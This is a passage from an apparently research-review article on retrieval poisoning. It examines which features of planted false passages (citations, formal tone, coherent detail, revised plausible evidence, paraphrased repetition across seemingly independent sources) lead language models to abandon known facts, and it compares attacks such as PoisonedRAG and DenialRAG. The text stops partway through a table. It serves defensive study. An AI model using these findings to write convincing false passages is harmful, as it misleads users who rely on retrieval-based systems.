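Either way, the finding has little bearing on poisoned passages, because the attacker can't write the user's message. If anything, it suggests that a user who mentions the March 2016 date in the question would partly protect the system from a passage that gives the date as April 2015.

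### Whether models check the citation

Checking a citation involves finding out whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A model that only answers from five retrieved passages can't look anything up, but it can compare the citation with what it remembers or notice that the citation looks odd.

Invented citations can look real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of the references that GPT-3.5 supplied for short literature reviews were fabricated, as were 18% of GPT-4's. The fabricated references often combined a real author's name with a made-up title, which makes them hard to spot by inspection. An attacker who invented citations deliberately could presumably make them at least as convincing as these accidental ones.

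In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested how seven models respond to real and invented citations. They attached an author, a publication and a year to true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Another model judged whether each response contained a hallucination, meaning false or invented content.

The effect of adding an invented citation to a false claim varied by model. It lowered the hallucination rates of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini by 7 to 14 points, raised those of two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini by up to 5 points, and made no clear difference to DeepSeek V3.2. A bare citation therefore does not reliably make models more likely to accept a falsehood.

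The prestige of the cited publication hardly mattered. Khurana and colleagues sorted publications into four tiers of prestige, and no model's hallucination rate rose or fell steadily across them. An invented article in an obscure journal had about as much influence as one in *Nature*. This is consistent with the small gap between government and social media sources in Gemma 3 4B, but harder to reconcile with the consistent ranking that Schuster and colleagues found across 13 models. One possible reason is that a source's standing matters more when the model can compare it with a rival source than when it sees only a single citation.

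Attaching an invented citation to a true claim also raised the hallucination rate in every model, by 3 to 22 points. Khurana and colleagues interpret this as models denying facts they would otherwise have accepted. But the judge gave each response only one verdict, so the rate may also include responses that accepted the true claim but repeated the invented citation as genuine.

Real citations had much the same effect as invented ones. On true claims, real citations raised GPT 5.4 mini's rate by 16 points and invented ones raised it by 20, while both kinds raised DeepSeek's by about 3. If the models had been checking whether the sources existed, the two kinds should have had quite different effects. But half of the citations came from a different field from the claim, which weakens this evidence because many of the real ones couldn't have supported the claim either. The citations also gave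 no article title, so even a careful human reader would have had trouble tracing some of them.

A model could notice without looking anything up that a paper from a medical journal is poor support for a claim about contract law. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5's hallucination rate differed by less than a percentage point between citations from the right field and citations from the wrong one. For most combinations of model and subject, citations from the wrong field increased hallucination more than citations from the right one.

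Models also do badly when asked explicitly to judge credibility. Li, Guo and colleagues gave five older models the true and false versions of a passage and asked which was more trustworthy. When told which version came from the user and which from the database, the models chose the true one only 49% to 59% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When given the true version alone, they answered the question correctly 88% to 94% of the time. The two versions differed in little besides the answer, so the models could rely only on their own knowledge of the fact. Similarly, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a language model's confidence didn't properly reflect how unreliable its evidence was.

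Chang and colleagues recommend that systems assess the evidence and its source instead of relying on the authority's endorsement, and that they check new claims against the wider internet. A model with a search tool could at least try to find the museum's review of Apple's records. DenialRAG's passage about *Chicago Fire* would be harder to check because it doesn't name a document to look up.

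## Do encyclopedic tone, confidence and detail make a falsehood more convincing?

An encyclopedic tone, confident phrasing and plenty of detail can also make a poisoned passage sound reliable, even if it cites no one. Attack papers usually vary all three at once, because a language model writes their passages and its prose tends to have these qualities anyway.

Tone, specificity and plausibility are easy to confuse. Tone is how a passage is phrased, specificity is how much detail it gives, and plausibility is how well its content fits what the reader already knows. A passage dating the iPhone SE to 15 April 1915 would be implausible even if it read like an encyclopedia entry and named the venue and the price.

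### One false claim in 19 wordings

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating the effect of wording. They built a benchmark, EoBench, by taking 3,462 facts from PopQA and replacing each true answer with another of the same type, so that, for example, London becomes the capital of France. They then used sentence templates to express each falsehood in 19 ways.

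The model sees one such sentence and answers yes or no, in separate prompts, to whether London is the capital and whether Paris is. It counts as following the sentence only if it answers yes for London and no for Paris, and as following its memory only if it does the reverse. Both questions are needed because some models favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question is. The known-fact filter keeps a fact only if the model answers both questions correctly without the sentence.

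The researchers tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and dropped two that knew too few of the facts. For each of the other 16, they ranked the wordings by context-following rate (CFR). Ten wordings had an average rank significantly different from what random ordering would produce:

| Wording | How it presents the claim about London | Persuasiveness compared with chance |
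|---|---|---|
| Child-directed | Explains it as if to a small child | Higher |
| Imperative | Tells the reader to remember it | Higher |
| Formal | Uses official vocabulary | Higher |
| Authority | Attributes it to a reference work | Higher |
| Supposition | Asks the reader to suppose it | Higher |
| Emotional | Demands that the reader accept it | Higher |
| Counterfactual | Says it would be true if Berlin weren't Germany's capital | Lower |
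| Belief report | Says that the speaker's brother believes it | Lower |
| Hedged | Says that it might be true | Lower |
| Question | Asks whether it isn't true | Lower |

Part of this ranking reflects what the sentences mean rather than how they sound. Saying that somebody's brother believes London is the capital of France doesn't imply that London is the capital, and a counterfactual implies that it isn't, so a model that still answers Paris has interpreted those sentences correctly. A model asked to suppose that London is the capital may answer London just to follow the instruction.

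Formal, child-directed and emotional wordings are better evidence about tone, because they all assert the claim. All three ranked above chance, so a formal tone seems to help, but so do baby talk and angry insistence. Informal, poetic, sarcastic and social-media wordings didn't differ significantly from chance.

The comparison with chance is also limited evidence about formal tone. An average rank above chance means that a wording did well among the 19, several of which don't assert the claim at all, but not that it beat a plain statement. The plain statement wasn't significantly above chance, but that alone doesn't establish a difference between the two. Some formal sentences also change the vocabulary, for example by calling France the French Republic.

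Larger models were generally harder to persuade. In the Llama and Gemma families, the CFR tended to fall as the models grew, which Du, Wastl and colleagues tentatively attributed to larger models having stronger memories. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models were an exception, with a high CFR at every size for most kinds of wording. However, wording tended to make more difference in larger models. The smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model accepted almost everything, so wording could make little difference to it.

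Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually lowered the CFR too. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was an exception. Its tuned version followed the false sentences about 18 percentage points more often than the untuned one.

These results come from testing fairly small models with isolated template sentences and yes–no questions, so they may not carry over to a paragraph retrieved by a commercial system. EoBench also treats the sentences as things a user might say, and models may respond differently to the same words in a document. It does not combine wordings, as an attacker would by writing a formal sentence that also cites an authority.

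Wan, Wallace and Klein edited whole web paragraphs, which are more like retrieved passages, and found that a more neutral tone didn't make them more convincing. But their questions were contentious, and neither result concerns a full encyclopedic passage that contradicts a known fact.

### Whether "definitely" helps

In EoBench, a wording with "definitely" or a similar marker of certainty wasn't significantly more persuasive than chance. Du and colleagues had tested the same idea in 2024 on six Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the persuasion score to compare plain statements with ones that began with "Definitely".

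With yes–no questions, the emphatic statements tended to shift the models' probabilities more than the plain ones did, especially in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. With open questions, such as what the capital of a country is, they mostly didn't. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, the difference was significant for most topics with yes–no questions but for only a few with open ones.

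Du and colleagues suspect that models simply associate the word "definitely" with "yes". If so, the emphasis makes "yes", one of the two permitted answers, more likely without making the claim more believable. EoBench is consistent with this explanation, since a model that says yes to both of its questions counts as following neither the sentence nor its memory.

For open questions, the statement's relevance mattered much more. For 95% to 100% of topics, depending on the model, statements that mentioned the question's subject had significantly higher persuasion scores than statements about other subjects.

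Expressing doubt therefore seems to make a false claim less persuasive, but extra emphasis seems to add little once the claim is stated flatly. Most poisoned passages already state their claims flatly, so an attacker probably has little to gain from making them more emphatic.

### Detail and coherence

A more detailed passage can also contradict itself in more places. Early experiments on knowledge conflicts had this problem because they made false passages by swapping one name for another. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a sentence that was altered to make London the capital of the United States but still mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. The models they tested, including GPT-4, often kept their remembered answers when given passages like this.

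Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the contradicting answers. The passages were coherent throughout, and the models accepted most of them. When two such passages were the only evidence in the prompt, the CFR on PopQA questions was 96% for ChatGPT, 91% for GPT-4 and 84% for PaLM 2.

However, many of those passages were true. The researchers selected answers that a model gave consistently, whether right or wrong, and the passages contradicting wrong answers gave the correct ones. Without documents, ChatGPT had given about as many wrong answers as right ones. The high rates therefore include cases where models accepted a correction, as well as cases where they abandoned a correct answer. All of these models are also several generations old.

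Another of their tests shows more directly how much the supporting text contributes. ChatGPT saw two passages, one agreeing with its remembered answer and one contradicting it. Xie and colleagues then cut one of the passages down to its answer alone:

| Evidence shown to ChatGPT | Chose the contradicting answer | Kept its remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages in full | 56.7% | 42.7% |
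| Contradicting passage cut to its answer | 18.8% | 79.9% |
| Agreeing passage cut to its answer | 54.9% | 43.9% |

Removing the supporting text cut the contradicting answer's success by two-thirds, but removing it from the remembered answer changed almost nothing. The researchers' explanation is that the model's weights already hold the background to the remembered answer but not to the falsehood, so only the falsehood needs support from the prompt.

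The test can't show which part of the text caused the effect. The full passages were longer, and ChatGPT tended to prefer the longer of two passages anyway. They also mixed detail with other cues. One very specific but quite implausible passage claims that the Mauritanian town of Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing an official government website and then describing a royal palace, museums and galleries.

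There is better evidence that coherence by itself makes a passage more convincing. For questions that require several steps of reasoning, Xie and colleagues took the passage of evidence that ChatGPT had relied on and presented the same facts separately. In 38.2% of cases, ChatGPT switched to the opposing side, whose evidence was still a single passage. An attacker can exploit this by writing a passage that connects all its claims, while genuine retrieved passages often contain only fragments of an answer.

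### Evidence that is hard to disprove

The plausibility of the answer makes a large difference. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 resisted implausible contradictions about twice as often as plausible ones. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the plausibility of both the answer and its supporting evidence.

GPT-4.1 distorted genuine news articles into false claims at three levels of difficulty. Easy claims openly contradict the facts, medium claims mix accurate context with invented details, and hard claims stay close to the article but subtly change its conclusion. The 4,800 claims cover eight subject areas, including health and sport.

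Each claim came with invented supporting evidence, in a first draft and in revised versions. The revisions removed conflicts with well-known facts while preserving the misleading story. Seven model configurations then rated how far they believed each claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-5 gave these average ratings:

| Evidence shown to GPT-5 | Easy claims | Medium claims | Hard claims |
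|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| First draft | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| Revised three times | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

The first drafts of the evidence hardly changed GPT-5's ratings, and made it slightly more sceptical of the medium and hard claims. The revised evidence raised its ratings by 1.7 to 2 points compared with no evidence. GPT-5 still rated the easy claims, which were obviously false, just below the midpoint of the scale, but it came close to believing the hard ones.

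The other models showed the same pattern. Their ratings of hard claims ranged from 1.90 to 2.56 without evidence and from 3.36 to 4.07 with revised evidence. A single revised piece of evidence raised GPT-5's belief by 85%.

Every version of the evidence supported the same claim, and GPT-4.1's first drafts were already fluent, so fluent support was evidently not enough. Removing the contradictions probably explains much of the improvement, but the revisions also made the evidence read more like credible journalism. The experiment therefore doesn't completely separate the effect of plausibility from that of tone.

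Reasoning didn't protect Qwen-Turbo either. With revised evidence, it rated the hard claims 4.05 when it reasoned before answering and 3.36 when it didn't. Without evidence, its ratings were almost the same in both modes. Wan, Wu and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons more tends to build on the premises in its prompt, and so gives more weight to whether the evidence is coherent than to whether it is true. This hypothesis concerns one model, but it fits the results on coherence.

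It's less clear whether these models abandoned facts they knew. A low rating without evidence may mean that the model knew the facts, or only that an unsupported claim sounded doubtful. The hard claims in particular concern details of news stories rather than famous facts, and a model that had never read the article wouldn't have known them. A model that gives a false claim a rating of 4 also won't necessarily give the false answer to a question. Still, the false evidence did affect the models' advice. In a separate test with 800 requests for advice, 29% of GPT-5's recommendations changed after it saw the evidence.

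### False documents about health

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) compared false documents about health that were made in different ways. They used 27 questions about general health, such as whether duct tape removes warts, and 22 about COVID-19. They put one document at a time into the prompt, without using retrieval.

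The table gives the share of GPT-5's answers that agreed with the medical evidence when the user asked the question neutrally. It includes four of the study's six kinds of machine-written document:

| Document in the prompt | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Genuine helpful web page | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Genuine misleading web page | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Misleading page paraphrased by a model | 57.7% | 85.5% |
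| Helpful page with its facts inverted | 37.1% | 82.9% |
| Text modelled on misleading pages about the same question | 6.5% | 59.1% |
| Text written from only the question and the false answer | 2.6% | 31.1% |

The last kind of document misled all six models in the study the most. GPT-5 answered most of the general health questions correctly on its own but almost none when given one of these documents, so it must have abandoned most of the answers it knew.

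The pages with inverted facts were credible, detailed health pages whose claims a model had reversed. If looking reliable were what made a page persuasive, these should have been among the most effective documents, but GPT-5 still answered 37% of the general health questions correctly after reading one. The rest of the text may still have fit the true answer, as it did in the sentence about London and the Washington Monument.

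Amirshahi and colleagues think the documents written from scratch were more persuasive because they were more fluent, covered more of the topic and sounded more confident, but they didn't test these features separately. The documents may instead have been more persuasive because each was written for one question and one answer, and so addressed the question more directly than an ordinary web page does. Wan, Wallace and Klein found that such relevance mattered more than a polished style.

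The models also resisted falsehoods about COVID-19 much better than falsehoods about general health. GPT-5 answered both sets of questions about equally well when it had no documents, so its unaided accuracy doesn't explain the gap. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have paid special attention to COVID-19 misinformation when training the models. But the two sets of pages came from different web collections, and with so few questions, a handful of unusually easy or hard ones could account for part of the difference.

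### Whether models prefer machine-written text

Language models write most of the poisoned passages used in experiments, so some of the passages' success could come from a general preference for machine-written prose. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) reports what looks like this preference in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models.

In that study, each model received a Wikipedia passage and a passage it had written, only one of which led to the correct answer. The researchers matched the passages for length and put them in random order. On Natural Questions items, GPT-4 answered correctly 91% of the time when its own passage was the right one, but only 18% of the time when the Wikipedia passage was. It had answered all the questions in the second group correctly when it saw only the Wikipedia passage.

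Models preferred their own passages even when those passages disagreed with their memory, so agreement with memory does not fully explain the preference. They also favoured passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

The study attributes the preference mainly to two other properties of the passages. The machine-written ones were more similar to the question, since a model had written them to answer it, and the preference was stronger where the difference in similarity was larger. They were also complete, while the Wikipedia passages were excerpts of about 100 words that could begin or end in the middle of an explanation. Human writing can have both properties, so a short, complete answer written by a person would presumably have much the same advantage.

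Choosing between two passages isn't the same as giving up a known fact, and when the machine-written passage was wrong, the model that wrote it often had no correct answer in memory. The models are also old, but the results of Amirshahi and colleagues support the same conclusion with newer ones. On both sets of questions, all six models answered correctly more often after reading a model's paraphrases of misleading health pages than after reading the genuine misleading pages. If machine prose were persuasive in itself, the paraphrases should have misled them at least as often. The comparison is rough because the researchers didn't match each paraphrase with its original, and some paraphrases may have weakened the false claim. Even so, the machine-written documents that misled models most were the ones written specifically to answer the question.

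## Does repeating a false claim in different words make a model accept it?

An attacker who has planted a sentence falsely dating the iPhone SE to April 2015 can reword it and plant it again, in the same passage or in others. The new versions add no argument or detail, but they might still help persuade a model, because people tend to believe what they have heard before.

### How repetition affects people

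Psychologists call people's tendency to believe repeated statements more readily the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977, in an experiment summarised in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026). College students rated the validity of 60 statements over three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in more than one session, and the students gave these higher ratings, whether they were true or false.

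Repeating a statement reliably makes people rate it as truer, but the effect is fairly small. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that people rate repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. Rewording doesn't seem to weaken the effect. It was 0.36 for exact repetition and 0.63 for reworded statements with the same meaning, but few experiments used reworded statements and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

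The usual explanation is fluency, or how easily people process a statement. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, point out that fluency and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. They showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and the more often people saw a statement, the truer it seemed. According to a rival account, which *Illusory implications* attributes to Gilbert, people at first believe any idea they entertain and must then "unbelieve" it.

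In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made falsehoods seem truer even to people who knew better. Researchers had long assumed that knowledge limits this effect. In one example from the study, quoted in Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods*, participants read that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots. They then rated the claim as truer, even if they could correctly name the kilt when asked.

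Fazio and colleagues compared two accounts of how this happens, which Schmidt and Heck (2026) set out formally in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that they rely on fluency and so answer "true", and G the probability that they guess "true" when they do neither. If people consult their knowledge first, the probability that they call a false statement true is

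P = (1 − K) · [F + (1 − F) · G].

If they go by fluency first, it is

P = F + (1 − F) · (1 − K) · G.

The order can make a large difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. The chance of accepting the falsehood then rises from 5.5% to 6.5% if knowledge comes first, and from 14.5% to 33.5% if fluency comes first.

The fluency-first account fitted the results of Fazio and colleagues' second experiment better. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* reanalyses data from 39 participants in that experiment, who judged 176 statements, half of which they had seen before. Schmidt and Heck's three newer experiments also suggest that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones. However, these experiments couldn't rule out the knowledge-first account if people's knowledge of the true statements differed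 from their knowledge of the false ones. Repetition therefore fairly clearly affects judgements about familiar facts, but it is less clear that it overrides knowledge a person has retrieved.

### When repetition is evidence

Researchers who study repetition in language models use the word for several different things:

- Exact copies give the same text more than once.
- Paraphrases restate the claim in new words within one passage.
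- Several passages from one source can each make the claim, as when a website has three pages about the iPhone SE.
- Several apparently independent sources can each make the claim.

Normally, only agreement between independent sources is further evidence. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the iPhone SE came out in March 2016, so that the odds on April 2015 are 1 to 19. Suppose also that a source is four times as likely to give the April date if that date is right as it is if the date is wrong. One such source raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. With n independent sources,

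new odds = old odds × 4ⁿ,

so three of them raise the odds to 64 to 19, or about 77%. Three copies or paraphrases of a single source should leave the probability at 17%, because whatever led the source to make the claim once also explains the repetitions.

An attacker can mislead even a reader who correctly discounts repetition from a single source, by attributing the planted passages to different sources. *PoisonedRAG* plants five passages per question, which can also look like independent confirmation. The attack succeeded more often with each added passage, but each one also replaced a clean passage, so the increase combines the effect of repetition with the loss of opposing evidence.

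### Copies, paraphrases and added detail

Li and colleagues extended their test in which a model reads one sentence that contradicts the answer it gives from memory, such as a claim that season 4 of *Chicago Fire* has 15 episodes. They showed the sentence once, repeated it exactly, added paraphrases, or gave details such as the title and release date of the season's first episode. They kept the number of sentences the same when comparing copies, paraphrases and added detail.

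The table shows how often each model chose the contradicting answer on Natural Questions items:

| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.2 3B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 93% | 97% | 60% | 75% | 48% | 56% |
| The same sentence three times | 93% | 97% | 76% | 73% | 81% | 88% |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 97% | 99% | 83% | 87% | 87% | 93% |
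| Three sentences with added detail | 94% | 98% | 81% | 84% | 59% | 71% |
| The sentence and two sentences of detail | 96% | 99% | 85% | 88% | 70% | 84% |

The last two rows cover slightly fewer questions, on which a single sentence was up to 4 points more effective.

Every model accepted false claims more often when they were paraphrased than when they were copied exactly, by 1 to 14 points. But the models differed in how much repetition itself affected them. Three identical sentences raised GPT-4's acceptance rate from 48% to 81%, and rewording two of them added only 6 more points. With two sentences, GPT-4's rate was almost the same whether the second was a copy (78%) or a paraphrase (80%). Exact copies didn't raise ChatGPT's rate at all, but paraphrases raised it by 12 points. The two Llama 2 models accepted nearly everything after one sentence, so repetition could add little.

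Claude's figures rose instead because it chose "uncertain" less often, on 42% of questions after a single sentence and 7% with two paraphrases added. It seldom kept its remembered answer even after a single sentence. Repetition therefore led Claude to accept false claims it had been uncertain about, while its context-following rate barely changed.

Li and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing a false claim gets models to accept it more often than adding detail does. This is clearly true of GPT-4 and Claude, but the difference was only 1 to 3 points for the other four models. GPT-4's acceptance seems to depend on how directly the evidence states the answer. When a direct statement of the answer replaced one sentence of a detailed three-sentence passage, GPT-4's acceptance rate rose from 59% to 70%, although the passage did not get longer.

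Strongly remembered facts were still harder to displace, whatever the style of the evidence. But adding two paraphrases to the single sentence cut the share of questions on which GPT-4 kept its remembered answer from 50% to 11% on Natural Questions, and from 13% to 1% on PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects.

These are the best figures available on rewording a claim within one passage, but the models are old, chose their answers from a list, and saw no clean passage alongside the repeated claim. Li and colleagues also started from whatever answer a model remembered, right or wrong, so some of the changes were probably corrections.

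### Repetition and majorities

Earlier work had found that models tend to side with the majority when documents disagree. Schuster and colleagues point out that a majority also puts more text in the prompt, so the models might have been responding to the amount of text rather than the number of sources. To separate the two, they extended their experiment with fictional entities, in which models overall trusted government agencies most.

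Each prompt contained one table from a government agency and a conflicting claim from social media. Schuster and colleagues presented the social media claim in three ways and measured how far each changed the models' preference between the sources, compared with a prompt that showed each claim once:

| Social media claim | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
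| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 points |
| One table that names two users as its sources | 6.2 points |

In both versions with two tables, all 13 models came to prefer the social media claim to the government one. When the same two users appeared above a single table, the models still preferred the government claim. A second copy of the table had about five times as much effect as a second source. When there were two copies, attributing the second to a different user added only 4 points.

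Repetition also worked without a source. Most models preferred a repeated table marked as having no source to a sourced table that appeared once, reversing their usual preference for sourced tables. The effect was even stronger when neither table had a source, so sources still had some influence.

Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the credibility of each source and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. The instruction helped more against repetition by one user than against agreement between two, which is reasonable because agreement between two users may be real evidence.

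Because the entities were fictional, the experiment didn't test whether repetition can override facts a model has already learned. The tables were exact copies, so it also didn't test whether paraphrases would have worked equally well. The results do show that these models don't distinguish repeated claims from corroborated ones as well as they should.

### Training a model to ignore copies

Further training worked better than instructions. Schuster and colleagues used knowledge distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the answers of another, the teacher. Both started as Gemma 3 4B, and only the student changed. It saw each conflict in two forms, one with each table shown once and one with a table repeated. Training minimised

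L = 0.2 · D[T(U) ‖ S(U)] + 0.8 · D[T(U) ‖ S(R)].

U is the prompt without repetition and R is the prompt with it. T and S are the probabilities the teacher and student give to the two possible answers, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure behind the persuasion score. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second term makes the student respond to a repeated table as the teacher does without the repetition.

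They trained the student on 1,500 conflicts about 12 entities, with newspapers and individuals as the sources. They tested it on the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users, and added a prompt that told it to consider the sources. The results are averages over seven training runs:

| Sources compared | Effect of repetition before | After | Preference for government without repetition, before | After |
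|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 points | 9.6 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government and social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

In the comparison with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. In the comparison with social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government grew.

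Encouragingly, the training carried over to kinds of source the student hadn't seen. But Schuster and colleagues trained and tested only one small model on neat tables, and they don't know whether the method would work in more realistic settings. The training also didn't cover reworded claims, which an attacker can use instead of exact copies.

After training, the model also treated two tables from different users more like one table naming both, although the training included no examples of agreement between different sources. This makes the model more consistent, but it might give too little weight to real corroboration. Deleting duplicates from the collection would have solved the problem in this experiment without any training. Schuster and colleagues note that duplicates are much harder to identify in a real collection, and that deleting them regardless of source would be a mistake.

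### Testing models for illusory truth

The experiments described so far measured which answer a model chose. Two others copied the psychologists' method by having models rate how true a statement was.

The older study, *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023), tested 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated with a version of GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements on truth, interest, sentiment or importance, then rated a second set of 32, half of which had appeared in the first. GPT-3 retained nothing between prompts, so the second prompt began with a summary of its earlier ratings.

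Griffin and colleagues used four kinds of rating to test whether repetition affects a statement's apparent truth in particular. Familiarity can also make a statement seem more pleasant or important, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect, and a model might give higher numbers to anything it has seen before. The effect is specific to truth only if the truth ratings rise more than the others.

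They described the change with

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5),

where r is a statement's average rating when it is new, r′ is its average after an earlier encounter, and 3.5 is the middle of the six-point scale. The offset is the gain for a statement rated in the middle of the scale, and the tilt shows whether the gain depends on the starting rating. For truth, the offset was 0.54 in GPT-3 and 0.26 in people. None of the other ratings rose significantly in either group, so both showed a truth-specific effect.

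The tilt for truth was negative in both groups, so statements with low initial ratings gained the most. Random error in the ratings produces some of this pattern, because a statement that happens to score very low once will tend to score higher the next time. The negative tilt therefore doesn't by itself show that obvious falsehoods benefit most from repetition.

The effect disappeared in both groups when participants had rated the statement's truth in the first round. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern across studies of people, with an effect of 0.10 when participants first judged truth and 0.42 when they first did an irrelevant task.

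GPT-3 is now mainly of historical interest. Bouleimen and colleagues tested four newer small models with the same 100 statements, this time in a simulated social media feed. Each model read five batches of four posts and chose whether to comment on, share or ignore each one. One statement appeared in every batch. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher the repeated statements scored than the new ones, over about 336,000 ratings in all:

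| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma showed a clear truth-specific effect, but its importance and sentiment ratings also rose by more than half a point, so much of the increase in its truth ratings may have been part of a general rise. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, but its importance ratings rose even more, which looks like a mere-exposure effect. GPT-5 nano's truth ratings didn't change significantly.

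Llama is harder to classify because its truth ratings rose while its other ratings fell. Bouleimen and colleagues describe this as a small illusory truth effect alongside a reversed exposure effect, but a difference of a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale has little practical importance.

Ratings also depended on the surrounding posts. Differences between feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation, as much as differences between the statements themselves. Each model had already reacted to the repeated post, and its comments or shares were still in the prompt when it gave its rating, so some of the effect may come from models staying consistent with those reactions.

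Neither experiment shows much about whether repetition can overturn well-known facts. Most readers couldn't judge many of the statements, such as that the Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches, and neither team tested the models' prior knowledge. A few statements were plainly false, but GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the highest possible, when it hadn't seen the statement before, so repetition had no correct belief to overcome. People gave it 2.0. Even if five readings raised a model's rating of a claim about an obscure aqueduct by one point, repetition might not weaken its belief in a well-known fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

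Bouleimen and colleagues mention a study by Fastowski and Kasneci that did test questions the models initially answered correctly. Repeated false information quickly affected the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o withstood it. The GPT results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that repetition removed most of GPT-4's resistance, which suggests that how the prompt presents the repeated claim matters a lot.

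### Why repetition might work

Fluency has a rough counterpart in language models. A sentence usually becomes more predictable to a model once it has appeared in the prompt. If predictability made models more likely to accept a claim, exact copies should be at least as effective as paraphrases, because they are more predictable. But Li and colleagues found that paraphrases were more effective in all six models. This result and the mixed results on truth ratings make fluency a weak general explanation, though it may still apply to some models, such as Gemma.

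It would be more sensible for a model to count sources, but Schuster and colleagues' results are strong evidence that models don't. Naming a second user above a single table changed little. The second name may be easy to overlook, but that doesn't explain why two tables from the same user were nearly as persuasive as two tables from different users.

The simplest explanation is that models copy whatever answer appears most often in the prompt. This fits both Schuster and colleagues' results and GPT-4's large response to exact copies. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT ignored exact copies but responded to paraphrases that stated the answer just as many times. Perhaps several wordings are more likely to include one that closely matches the question, and Wan, Wallace and Klein found such matches persuasive. ChatGPT may also have learned to disregard exact duplicates, which are often errors in a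 document. Li and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

So copying is the best-supported explanation for the effect of exact repetition, but paraphrases probably work partly for another reason. To find out more, researchers would need to vary the wording and the number of sources separately, using facts that a model has been shown to know.

### Claims repeated across the web

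A single campaign can publish the same false claim on many websites. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2024 report by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, as a sign that repeated disinformation is already a practical problem for language models.

NewsGuard's audits test how chatbots respond to false claims that are already in circulation. Unlike experiments with fictional tables, these audits can show that chatbots pass on claims that many sites have repeated, but they can't show that the repetition is the cause. A search tool is more likely to find a claim that appears on a hundred sites, and the claim is more likely to have been in the model's training data. If reliable outlets haven't rebutted it, the prompt may contain nothing that contradicts it. To isolate the effect of repetition, an auditor would have to change only the number of copies in the prompt, which is easy with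 a test collection but very hard with a live search engine.

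## Which framings work best when they are tested side by side?

Most of the experiments so far compared a single framing with a bare assertion, and each used its own models, questions and scoring, so we can't tell from their success rates which framing works best. Zhurekbay and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing DenialRAG and four earlier attacks under the same conditions. They planted one passage per question in a system that retrieves five, used 100 questions from each of three datasets, and ran every attack on eight models from four companies.

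Four of the five attacks each represent a framing. The one-passage form of PoisonedRAG simply asserts the false answer, AuthChain adds an authority cue, DenialRAG denies the true answer, and the natural-prose version of CorruptRAG calls the true answer outdated. The fifth injects an instruction, so it is useful here only for comparison.

### The ranking depends on the model

Denial was the most effective framing on Mistral-7B, a small open model. On GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, it did no better than a bare assertion:

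| Model and framing | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
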